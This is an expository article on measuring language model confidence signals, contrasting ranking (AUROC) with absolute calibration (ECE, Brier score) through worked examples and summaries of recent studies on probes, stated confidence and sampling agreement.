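# Can a Model's Internal Confidence Set Correct Probabilities, or Only Rank Its Outputs?

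## What it means to rank outcomes and to give their true frequency

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can record these probabilities and the hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that the model's layers pass to one another. Researchers use these records to estimate how likely an answer is to be right. Some average the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Others ask the model whether its answer is true and take the probability of the word "True", or train a probe, a small classifier that predicts correctness from the hidden states. A *confidence signal* is any such number that should rise with the chance that an output is correct, including a percentage that the model writes when a user asks how sure it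 is.

The *outcome* is whether the output was correct or the task succeeded, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. Someone has to determine this independently of the model, for instance by comparing the output with a reference answer or running the program the model wrote.

A signal can match outcomes in two ways. It has good *ranking*, usually called discrimination in the literature, if correct outputs tend to get higher scores than incorrect ones. It has the right *level*, or absolute calibration, if outputs scored 0.7 are correct 70% of the time, and likewise for every other score. Neither property implies the other, and published work often reports only one. For example, *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) notes that research on one popular family of signals has mostly measured ranking and neglected calibration.

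### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and an internal signal sorts the answers into two groups. It marks 700 answers "high", and 560 of these are correct (80%). It marks 300 "low", and 60 of these are correct (20%). Overall accuracy, also called the base rate, is 620 out of 1,000, or 62%. Signals A and B both use this sorting and differ only in the numbers they assign to the two groups. Signal C gives every answer the same number.

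| | Value for the 700 "high" answers | Value for the 300 "low" answers | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Signal B | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Signal C | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.24 |

The last three columns hold the standard measures of ranking, of level and of the two together.

### Measuring the ranking

AUROC is short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, one moves a threshold across the signal's values and plots, at each position, the share of correct answers above the threshold against the share of incorrect answers above it. The area has a plainer reading, which Gneiting and Walz (2019), in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, set out. Draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random, with scores S₁ and S₀. Then

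AUROC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀),

so that a tie counts half. A useless signal gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

The example has 620 × 380 = 235,600 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. In 560 × 240 = 134,400 of them, the correct answer is "high" and the incorrect one is "low". In another 92,800, both answers are in the same group, so each pair counts as half. In the remaining 8,400, the correct answer is "low" and the incorrect one is "high", so these pairs count as zero. AUROC is therefore (134,400 + 46,400) / 235,600, or about 0.77.

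That count used only the order of the values 0.80 and 0.20, not the values themselves. The function f(x) = 0.87 + 0.15x turns Signal A into Signal B, and because f is strictly increasing, S₁ > S₀ holds exactly when f(S₁) > f(S₀), so AUROC stays the same. *proxymate* (2026) gives this proof for all strictly increasing functions and adds that a function that is flat in places can turn different scores into ties, which may change AUROC. For example, if a display shows both 0.99 and 0.90 as "90% or more", Signal B's AUROC drops to 0.5.

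Scores of 0.03 and 0.02 could also give an AUROC of 0.77, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Gneiting and Walz therefore describe it as a measure of *potential* predictive ability, and say that judging a signal's actual value in an application requires other methods.

### Measuring the level

Write C for the confidence and Y for the outcome. A signal is perfectly calibrated if P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c for every value c that it takes. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average distance from this condition, which *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) writes as

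ECE = E[ |P(Y = 1 | C) − C| ].

Most signals almost never take the same value twice, so in practice researchers sort the outputs into bins of similar confidence. They take the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of outputs. For Signal B this gives 0.7 × |0.80 − 0.99| + 0.3 × |0.20 − 0.90| = 0.34.

ECE depends on how the outputs are divided into bins. Some researchers use bins of equal width, while *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) uses ten bins with equal numbers of outputs. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) computed the ECE of one probe on the same 842 questions and got 0.050 with fifteen equal-width bins and 0.034 with ten. Wide bins can hide errors because overconfidence on some answers cancels underconfidence on others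 in the same bin.

Using a single bin measures only the *average level*, which compares mean confidence with overall accuracy. Signal B has a mean confidence of 0.963 and an accuracy of 0.62. The gap of 0.34 equals its ECE because B is too high in both groups. But the average can be exactly right while the individual values are wrong. A signal that gave 0.68 to the "high" answers and 0.48 to the "low" ones would average 0.62, but its ECE would still be 0.17. Reporting that a model is "62% confident and 62% accurate" compares only the averages. A reliability diagram plots the whole calibration curve, which shows the observed frequency at every level of confidence.

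### Scores that favour the true probability

ECE has a weakness as a target. Signal C has an ECE of zero, but so does any signal that always gives the base rate, which can't separate right answers from wrong ones. A proper scoring rule accounts for both calibration and this ability to separate answers. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) defines such a rule using S(x, y), the penalty for stating probability x when the outcome is y. The rule is proper if, for an event with true probability p, no stated value has a lower expected penalty than p. It is strictly proper if every other value has a higher expected penalty.

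The Brier score is the mean of (x − y)² over all outputs. It is strictly proper because the expected penalty works out as

E[(x − Y)²] = (x − p)² + p(1 − p),

and only the first term depends on x. The squaring is essential. With the plain distance |x − y|, a forecaster who believed in a probability of 0.8 would expect a penalty of 0.32 for saying so and only 0.20 for claiming certainty. The other common strictly proper rule, the logarithmic score, charges −log(x) when the event happens and −log(1 − x) when it does not, so confident errors become very expensive. On that score (with natural logarithms) Signal A gets 0.50, Signal C 0.66 and Signal B 1.21.

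The same algebra splits the Brier score in two once one groups the outputs by the value they received. In the form that *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) uses, let nₖ outputs receive the value qₖ, and let ȳₖ be the fraction of them that are correct. Then

Brier = (1/N) Σ nₖ (qₖ − ȳₖ)² + (1/N) Σ nₖ ȳₖ(1 − ȳₖ).

The first sum is the calibration part. For Signal B it is 0.7 × 0.19² + 0.3 × 0.70² = 0.172, and for Signal A it is zero. The second sum depends only on how the signal divides the answers into groups, so it is 0.16 for both signals. It would be zero if the answers in each group were all right or all wrong.

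In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the second sum further, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) recounts. That sum equals the *uncertainty*, ȳ(1 − ȳ), where ȳ is the base rate, minus the *resolution*, the variance of the group frequencies around the base rate. Meteorologists call the calibration part "reliability", which is confusing because a larger value means worse calibration.

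| | Uncertainty | Resolution (subtracted) | Reliability error (added) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal A | 0.236 | 0.076 | 0 | 0.160 |
| Signal B | 0.236 | 0.076 | 0.172 | 0.332 |
| Signal C | 0.236 | 0 | 0 | 0.236 |

Signal B contains information about which answers are wrong but still scores worse than a constant. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* states that a forecast beats the base rate only if its resolution exceeds its reliability error. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that the three-part split holds for every strictly proper score. He also showed that, of all forecasts computable from a given signal, the one with the best expected score replaces each value with the true frequency of correct outputs at that value. Doing this to Signal B produces Signal A. Finding those frequencies requires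 outcomes, or some substitute for them, because the frequencies can't be derived from the values 0.99 and 0.90 alone.

Resolution and AUROC both measure how well a signal separates cases, but one can change without the other. Swapping Signal A's two values would lower its AUROC to 0.23 but leave its resolution unchanged, because the same cases would still be grouped together. Resolution measures how much someone could learn from a signal if they knew how often the outcome occurred at each value.

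### Which decisions need which property

Ranking is enough when a decision depends only on the order of the outputs. For example, a reviewer might have time to check only 100 of the 1,000 answers and want those most likely to be wrong. With either Signal A or Signal B, she can draw all 100 from the "low" group and expect to find 80 errors, even though Signal B's numbers are inflated. With Signal C, she picks at random and can expect to find about 38.

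Choosing the best of several answers to one question also depends only on how they are ranked, but a high AUROC over a whole test set does not necessarily show that a signal can rank them. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives a thought experiment in which a model answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. A signal that gives 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one is perfectly calibrated and has a high AUROC. It cannot help choose between two answers to the same question, because both get the same score.

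Their experiments on nine models and four sets of reasoning questions supported this. They sampled many answers per question and weighted each answer's vote by its confidence. A yes-or-no confidence that the model wrote out had the lowest ECE after rescaling, 0.005, but it reduced the number of samples needed by only 10%. P(True), the probability the model assigns to its own answer being correct, had an ECE of 0.030 and reduced the number by 46%. How often a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one to the same question did predict the reduction. This happened in 52% of pairs for the yes-or-no rating and 62% for P(True). *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in a well-calibrated probe on two reasoning models. The probe mostly distinguished questions the model could answer from those it could not. Within questions, its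 AUROC was only 0.65 and 0.64, and picking the answer with the highest probe score did about as well as a majority vote.

The signal's level must be right when a decision compares it with a fixed number. For example, a rule might be to act only on answers with confidence above 95%. Under Signal B, 700 answers pass. Their confidence of 0.99 implies seven errors, but 140 of them are wrong. Under Signal A, no answers pass, which is correct because neither group is right 95% of the time.

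The losses from wrong decisions create such thresholds even when nobody sets one explicitly. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that a rational decision maker should act when the probability exceeds θ, where θ/(1 − θ) is the loss from acting wrongly divided by the loss from failing to act when acting was right. Ghosh and colleagues gave their models a choice of this kind, with one point for a correct answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for passing, so the threshold is two thirds. On the 1,000 answers, Signal A's user answers only the "high" group and earns 560 − 280 = 280 points. Signal C is always 0.62, so its user passes every time and gets zero. Signal B's user answers everything and loses 140 points, even though Signal B ranks the answers exactly as Signal A does.

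Computing an expected loss also requires the correct level, and whether a correct average is enough depends on the stakes. If every error causes the same loss, the average is enough. Signals A and C both predict the correct total of 380 errors, while B predicts 37. If an error in the "low" group causes ten times the loss of one in the "high" group, the true loss is 140 + 2,400 = 2,540 units. Signal A predicts this loss, but Signal C predicts only 1,406 units even though its average is correct.

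However, a correct level does not make up for weak ranking. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5% by declining to answer, the model had to discard 52% of its correct answers. The loss was about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and became negligible only from about 0.95. These percentages would shift with the distribution of scores, but the user of Signal A faces the same problem, because no threshold on that signal yields a set of answers with a 5% error rate.

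### Similar calibration error, different ranking

Signals that resemble A, B and C have been measured in real models. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tests two models of about two billion parameters each that take images as well as text. The models had to name the dish in each of 100 photographs from four options, first with clean images and then under six kinds of degradation, such as blur or poor light, at three levels of severity each. The paper compares the confidence that the model stated in words with an internal signal, the mean probability of the tokens in its answer. For one of the models, Qwen2-VL-2B, both signals had a low ECE in most conditions, roughly 0.02 to 0.12, and they looked alike in a reliability diagram for clean images. On those same images, the AUROC was 0.49 for the stated confidence and 0.92 for the internal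 signal. The stated confidence was almost constant at around 0.9, which is close to the accuracy of a model that is nearly always right.

The clean-image comparison is weak evidence because an accuracy of 0.99 on 100 photographs means there was only one error. An AUROC of 0.92 means that this wrong answer scored below about 91 of the 99 right ones. Degraded images are better evidence because they produced more errors. With seven wrong answers under strong motion blur, the AUROCs were 0.57 and 0.96, and with eight after heavy downscaling they were 0.50 and 0.95. The 95% intervals do not overlap in either case. Both signals failed under severe low light. Accuracy fell to 0.22, but average stated confidence stayed at 0.87, which is 0.65 too high, and the internal signal dropped by only 0.06.

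Ghosh and colleagues found the same pattern on text, using a larger sample. On the 842 questions, which had a base rate of 28%, they compared stated confidence, agreement among ten sampled answers, and a probe trained to predict whether sampled answers would disagree.

| | ECE (10 bins) | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
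| Agreement among samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence ranked first on ECE but last on Brier score. Its values clustered near the base rate, much like those of Signal C. The researchers had recalibrated the signals before comparing them, so the low ECEs partly reflect that step and do not show that the raw values were well calibrated. The comparison also covered only one model family, Qwen2.5.

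Signal B has real counterparts too. Xi and colleagues measured the confidence that the reasoning model Qwen3-14B stated in its answers to EntityQuestions, a set of factual questions. The model answered 27% of them correctly. Its AUROC was fairly good at 0.81, but its ECE was 0.53. Its Brier score was 0.455, more than twice the score of about 0.20 that always forecasting 27% would get.

### The same distinction in psychology

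Psychologists study confidence by having a person make a judgement and then rate how sure they are of it. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, apply the field's terms to language models. *Metacognitive sensitivity* is how well the ratings distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones. *Metacognitive calibration* is how closely the ratings match actual accuracy. They give the example of a person who rates every correct response at 100% and every incorrect one at 99%. This person's sensitivity is perfect, but their calibration is poor because none of the responses they rated at 99% is correct.

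Psychologists also warn that AUROC, which they call type 2 AUROC when the scores are confidence ratings, depends on how good the person is at the task itself. In signal detection theory, task skill is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. A higher d′ leaves more information for the confidence ratings to draw on. To adjust for this, psychologists estimate meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed ratings, and divide it by the actual d′. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings use all the available information.

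Servajean and Servajean had GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 perform three two-choice tasks, with at least 10,000 trials each, and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. Across models and tasks, AUROC tended to be higher where d′ was higher (a rank correlation of 0.9). Mistral on one task had a lower AUROC than DeepSeek on another, but a higher ratio. The ratio's correction for skill was designed for two-choice tasks, its assumptions may fail on open-ended questions, and researchers have recently disputed that the ratio is fully independent of skill. AUROC remains the usual measure for open-ended questions, and a difference in AUROC between two models or two sets of questions may come partly from a difference in how well the models do the task.

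## Reading a confidence signal and measuring how well it ranks

Researchers commonly use five kinds of confidence signal. They differ in how much extra computation they need and in whether someone must first label answers as right or wrong.

| Signal | What one computes | Extra running cost | Labels needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | Average log probability of the answer's tokens | Almost none | No |
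| P(True) | Probability of "True" when the model assesses its own answer | One more pass over question and answer | No |
| Stated confidence | A number or phrase that the model writes | A short extra generation | No |
| Agreement among samples, semantic entropy | How much several sampled answers differ | A full answer for every sample | No |
| Probe | Output of a small classifier that reads hidden states | Almost none after training | Yes |

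### Token probabilities

This signal only requires saving the probabilities that the model computes as it writes. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. Longer answers have more factors and so tend to have smaller products, which is why many researchers use the average logarithm instead. For an answer of L tokens,

c = (1/L) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, their product is 0.36, and the average of their natural logarithms is −0.34, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.71. Neither number is the chance that the answer is right. A model may split its probability among several phrasings of the same correct answer, so each one has a low probability.

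The same records yield other signals. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) computed six in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, including the lowest top-token probability anywhere in the answer, the average gap between the two likeliest tokens, and the highest entropy at any step. Entropy, −Σ p log p over all possible next tokens, is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. A minimum or maximum can reflect a single uncertain prediction, such as the year in an otherwise predictable sentence, while an average would dilute it.

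### Asking the model about its answer

P(True) is cheap because the model only has to read the question and the proposed answer, without writing anything.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, used a similar yes-or-no check. They had Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answer about 7,200 trivia questions and then judge whether each answer was correct. It got 75.5% of the questions right, and it judged 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its incorrect ones to be correct. These figures imply that an answer it accepted had about an 82% chance of being right, only slightly above the 75.5% for all answers, while an answer it rejected had about an 84% chance of being wrong.

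Stated confidence is the only one of these signals that needs no access to probabilities, no repeated sampling and no training, but it depends heavily on how the request is worded. Ghosh and colleagues asked five Qwen2.5 models for confidence in three formats: a whole number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and the choice between answering and passing described earlier. Before the experiment, they decided that the formats needed a rank correlation of at least 0.60 with each other for stated confidence to be treated as one stable quantity. The correlations were 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and the choice to pass, and −0.07 between numbers and the choice to pass.

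Part of the problem is that the confidence numbers barely varied. The models gave a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, yet in 26.8% of those cases they declined to answer when a wrong answer carried a penalty. This clustering also limits ranking because it produces many ties. The five models had at most 7 billion parameters, and larger models may respond more consistently.

### Agreement among samples

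A third approach is to have the model answer the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and use the fraction of samples that agree with the answer being scored. If that answer is itself one of ten samples, the fraction can take only ten values. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this coarseness as one reason to judge agreement by AUROC rather than calibration error.

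Counting identical strings understates agreement when answers differ only in phrasing. *Semantic entropy* avoids this by grouping the samples by meaning before measuring their spread. Suppose that seven of ten samples mean Paris, two mean Lyon and one means Marseille. If every sample counts equally, the semantic entropy is

−(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.80

with natural logarithms. It would be zero if all ten meant Paris, even in ten different wordings. High entropy means low confidence, so one reverses the sign before computing AUROC. Neither measure can catch an error that the model repeats every time, because ten samples with the same wrong answer agree perfectly.

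Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one answer, and it does not always improve the ranking. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) compares several signals for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on TriviaQA. The probability of the answer had an AUROC of 0.77. Semantic entropy took about 56 times as much computation and had an AUROC of 0.72, while P(True) took nine times as much and had an AUROC of 0.65. On the questions that Ghosh and colleagues used, however, agreement among samples separated right from wrong answers better than either a probe or stated confidence.

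### Training a probe

To train a probe, one runs the model on questions for which the outcomes are known and saves a hidden state from one layer, usually at the last token or averaged over all tokens. A linear probe then fits a weight to each number in the hidden state:

p̂ = σ(w · z + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here z is the hidden state, with each of its numbers rescaled to have mean zero and standard deviation one on the training data. Training fits w and b to predict the outcomes. Researchers try several layers, keep the best and measure its AUROC on new questions. A probe applied at the end of the question can only predict whether the model is likely to succeed, while one applied after the answer can also use what the model wrote.

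Published probes often differ in inputs, prompts, labels and test questions all at once, which makes it hard to tell why one works better than another. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied these choices separately in *From Signals to Transfer*. They extracted 19 feature sets from five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The features included raw hidden states, token probabilities, and measures of how the model divides its attention between the prompt and its own output. The seven datasets covered short factual answers, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice.

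When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, linear probes on raw hidden states or attention were consistently competitive, and more elaborate features did not reliably beat them. Adding token probabilities to hidden states helped, but joining the hidden states of all layers did not always help. Small neural networks improved results with the weaker features but added little with the strong ones. About 128 to 256 labelled examples were enough for a useful AUROC, and more labels improved it only modestly.

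The ranking also depended on the prompt. On two multiple-choice datasets, asking for a one-sentence explanation generally made the ranking worse than asking for the answer alone, even though it did not lower the model's accuracy. Long reasoning partly restored the ranking.

AUROC fell when Srey and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, especially when the type of question also changed. Raw hidden states and attention lost much of their advantage, perhaps because the probes had learned patterns specific to one task. Some simpler summaries transferred better to new datasets, including the ten highest token probabilities and a measure of how dispersed the model's internal states are. More complex probes generally did worse on new data.

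In a harder transfer test, three models wrote passages about 500 people, places, works and events, and a separate model split the passages into individual claims. Probes trained on the seven question sets ranked these claims usefully in some areas but were close to chance in others. With Qwen3-8B, the probes were among the best methods on average, but with Gemma and Llama, signals that need no training were often as good or better. A probe's AUROC on its own dataset is therefore a poor guide to how well it ranks outputs elsewhere.

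### Pooling easy and hard questions

Even on familiar data, a high AUROC may reflect only differences in difficulty between questions, as in the thought experiment by Taubenfeld and colleagues. In a small version of it, a model answers two questions ten times each, getting the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once. A signal gives every answer its question's success rate, 0.9 or 0.1. Of the 100 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, the signal orders 81 correctly, ties on 18 and orders one wrongly. Its pooled AUROC is 0.90, but its AUROC within each question is 0.50. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example with the same two values.

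*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) splits the pooled figure into two parts:

AUROC(pooled) = λ · AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between),

where λ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which both answers belong to the same question. In the example, λ is 0.18 and the AUROC between questions is 81/82, so the sum is 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

Many evaluations have only one answer per question, so λ is zero and the AUROC compares only answers to different questions. In that case, even a high AUROC cannot show that the signal detects a mistake in a particular answer, because question difficulty alone could produce the same value. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* recommends testing whether the signal in such evaluations improves on an explicit predictor of difficulty.

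Using the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same question as that predictor creates an artefact, because the rate leaves out the attempt under test. If the model got s of k attempts right, the rate is (s − 1)/(k − 1) for a correct attempt and s/(k − 1) for an incorrect one. Incorrect attempts therefore always score higher, and the predictor's AUROC within the question is exactly zero.

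Differences in difficulty can also make two signals appear to agree. Ghosh and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.086 between raw stated confidence and their probe's score when they pooled all models and question sets. After they calibrated each signal separately for every combination of model and question set, the correlation rose to 0.83. They attribute most of this rise to differences in difficulty between the combinations. For example, if a model is 20% accurate on one dataset and 80% accurate on another, calibration moves even two useless signals to about 0.2 on the first and 0.8 on the second. The signals then correlate strongly across the pooled data, although neither can distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either dataset.

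### Comparing with a classifier that reads only the text

A probe may also pick up information that anyone could get from the question or answer alone. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, using hard mathematics problems and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their probe was a small transformer that read hidden states from successive steps of the model's reasoning. For comparison, they trained a classifier on eleven features of the written reasoning, such as the number of sentences, the position of the final answer and how often the model checked its work or backtracked.

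| AUROC for predicting a correct final answer | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Text classifier | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Probe after removing five other variables | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The five variables were the length of the reasoning, the difficulty of the problem, its source, the length of the answer, and whether the answer was a number. The drop to about 0.73 means that these variables account for part of the probe's ranking. The researchers did not remove them from the text classifier's score, so its 0.78 should be compared with the probe's original 0.81, not 0.73.

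The gap of about 0.035 was statistically clear but smaller than the 0.05 that Subhnil and colleagues had required in advance. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised AUROC by about 0.04, so the hidden states contained some information that the text features lacked, though much less than an AUROC of 0.81 suggests on its own.

The text can be even more informative on factual questions. Ghosh and colleagues compared their probe, which predicts disagreement among sampled answers, with a classifier that used only which words appeared in the prompt. On factual recall, the word classifier did at least as well as the probe in 9 of 11 combinations of model and dataset at the earliest layer where the probe became useful. The probe often did better at deeper layers. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model on questions about obscure subjects, the word classifier scored 0.89, while the probe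 scored 0.88 at that early layer and 0.94 at its best layer.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much hidden states added to a more demanding baseline, which combined the prompt, the answer's wording and length, token probabilities, agreement among samples and stated confidence. In one task, two models had to recall the official identifiers of cybersecurity weaknesses and attack techniques, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that did not exist. Adding hidden states raised AUROC by only 0.002 for one model and 0.004 for the other. There was little room for improvement, because for one of the models the identifier's text alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, the gains were 0.029 and 0.060, even though hidden states used alone ranked those answers less well.

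A text classifier can also be the better tool for ranking. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), a trained text model that read the entire reasoning performed strongly, while token-probability statistics alone fell short of the best results. Someone who only needs a ranking may therefore not need to read hidden states.

### What the labels record

AUROC also depends on what counts as an error. Goel and colleagues gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and inserted a wrong result for an earlier step. A linear probe could tell the altered problems from the originals with an AUROC above 0.98. Models sometimes recovered from the inserted error, and the same probe was near chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong.

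Automatic grading introduces further errors. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, graded trivia answers by comparing their text with lists of accepted answers. A check against 1,200 human judgements showed that this method missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. It failed when a model put the right answer inside a longer sentence, which some models did far more than others.

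Cacioli changed the rule to accept such answers and recomputed the results. The measured accuracy of Mistral-7B rose from 43% to 56%, while the AUROC of its token probabilities fell from 0.86 to 0.79. An earlier version of the paper had reported a perfect inverse ordering, in which less accurate models had more informative confidence, but this ordering disappeared in the recomputed results. Biased labels can raise AUROC this way if a signal tracks the same feature that causes the grading errors. For example, if the grader wrongly fails long answers, a signal that falls with answer length will look better than it is.

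The labels used in training also affect how well a probe ranks answers. Srey and colleagues trained probes with three kinds of labels: word overlap with a reference answer, a score from a model trained to check factual consistency, and the judgement of a large language model. Probes trained on the language model's labels consistently had the highest AUROC. This is a reason to avoid word overlap, but if the same language model also grades the test answers, the comparison favours probes trained on its labels. The researchers note that their human checks found high but imperfect agreement with the language model.

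### Predicting which errors a model will detect and repair

For some uses, it matters whether a model will notice its mistake and whether it can correct it. In the experiment with Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict both. The probes read the hidden state at the line break just after the answer, before the model reached the instruction to check it.

Among incorrect answers, this probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.96 which ones the model would reject. The best combination of outward signals, such as token probability and stated confidence, reached 0.72. One figure in the paper gives 0.89 for what appears to be the same probe result, still well above 0.72. The 0.96 measures how well the probe predicted the model's verdict, not whether the answer was correct, and the model accepted most of the incorrect answers.

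The hidden state at the line break also affected the verdict. When the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with uninformative averages, the model could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, and d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original state at the line break in one layer raised d′ to 0.89. Removing only that state made no difference, apparently because the last token of the answer carried much of the same information.

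Repair was much harder to predict. The model changed 856 of its incorrect answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. The probe predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.48 for the outward signals. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.57. It was also higher, at 0.81 to 0.86, when the researchers gave Gemma a wrong answer it had not written. Gemma may have been able to answer many of those questions correctly from the start, so this test may partly measure which questions are easy for it.

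Mathematics experiments by Subhnil and colleagues show that a correctness probe can be worst at finding the errors that a retry is least likely to fix. They continued each failed attempt many times from different points to see whether it could still reach a correct answer. With a cutoff of 0.5, the probe for the 8-billion-parameter model missed 47% of failures in which a correct answer remained reachable throughout and 81% of those in which one step had made it unreachable. A probe with different training labels and a different design reversed this order while reading the same hidden states, so the order depends on how the probe is designed and trained.

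### Allowing for task performance

The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is meant to separate the quality of confidence ratings from skill at the task. Researchers estimate meta-d′ by counting how often each rating accompanies correct and incorrect responses, then finding the d′ with which an ideal observer would best reproduce those frequencies. If d′ is 2.0 and meta-d′ is 1.5, the ratings capture 75% of the sensitivity that task performance implies.

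Servajean and Servajean applied this ratio to tasks with two choices. Cacioli argues that it does not work for open-ended questions, where the model does not choose between two fixed alternatives. Researchers who apply it anyway have to treat "correct" and "incorrect" as the two alternatives. They then compute both d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of outcomes and confidence, which forces the ratio close to 1 whatever the quality of the signal. Cacioli withdrew the results that used this ratio in an earlier version of the paper.

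The replacement is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that the signal removes:

I(correct; confidence) / H(correct).

H is the entropy of the outcome, and I is the average reduction in that entropy from knowing the confidence. In the example with 1,000 answers, the outcome's entropy is 0.664. Knowing whether Signal A marked an answer "high" or "low" reduces it to 0.500, so the ratio is about 0.25. Signal B has the same ratio because it sorts the answers identically, and Signal C has a ratio of zero. Like resolution, this measure ignores the order of the scores.

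| Model, TriviaQA | Accuracy | Share of uncertainty removed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.76 |

These are Cacioli's corrected results for average token probability. The most accurate model had the least informative signal, but four models are too few to show a general relationship. On a second dataset, accuracy and informativeness had no rank correlation. The new measure ranks the four models in the same order as AUROC does. Its adjustment would matter more for models whose accuracies are further from 50%, where the entropy of the outcome changes faster.

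### A checklist for reporting ranking

1. Report AUROC within questions as well as the pooled value. This requires several answers per question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* computes AUROC separately for each question with both right and wrong answers, then averages these values with equal weight. The number of excluded questions should appear too, because the easiest and hardest questions are the most likely to drop out.

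2. Report the AUROC of a text baseline on the same test questions, and how much the signal adds to it. All answers to a question should go either into training or into testing. When Subhnil and colleagues divided their data by individual attempt instead, 97.6% of the test attempts shared a problem with a training attempt. Their AUROC hardly changed, but a probe that memorised problems would have benefited.

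3. Give a confidence interval and the number of incorrect answers. To calculate the interval, resample whole questions, because answers to the same question are not independent. Li and colleagues did this for the gain from hidden states as well, which is more informative than two separate intervals for the models being compared.

4. State who or what labelled the answers, and how often those labels match human judgement for each model and type of question. In a check of 200 grades by Ghosh and colleagues, people agreed with 97.5%. All five disagreements were correct mathematics answers that one automatic grader had marked wrong, and agreement for that grader was only 90%.

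## Checking whether the raw confidence is already at the right level

A signal doesn't need recalibration if its raw values already match how often the model is right. The best evidence that this is possible comes from base models, which are trained only to predict text. Post-training, the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a base model into an assistant, usually makes the values too high.

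### Early results from multiple-choice questions

The level is easiest to check on multiple-choice questions, because one can compare the probability the model gives to lettered options with how often options given that probability are right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) did this with four base models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. On the multiple-choice tasks in BIG Bench, a large collection of tests, the largest model was well calibrated, usually even without example questions in the prompt. Calibration improved with model size and with the number of examples.

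These results depended on the format. Each option was a single letter, so the model could not spread its probability over several phrasings of the same answer. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration got worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

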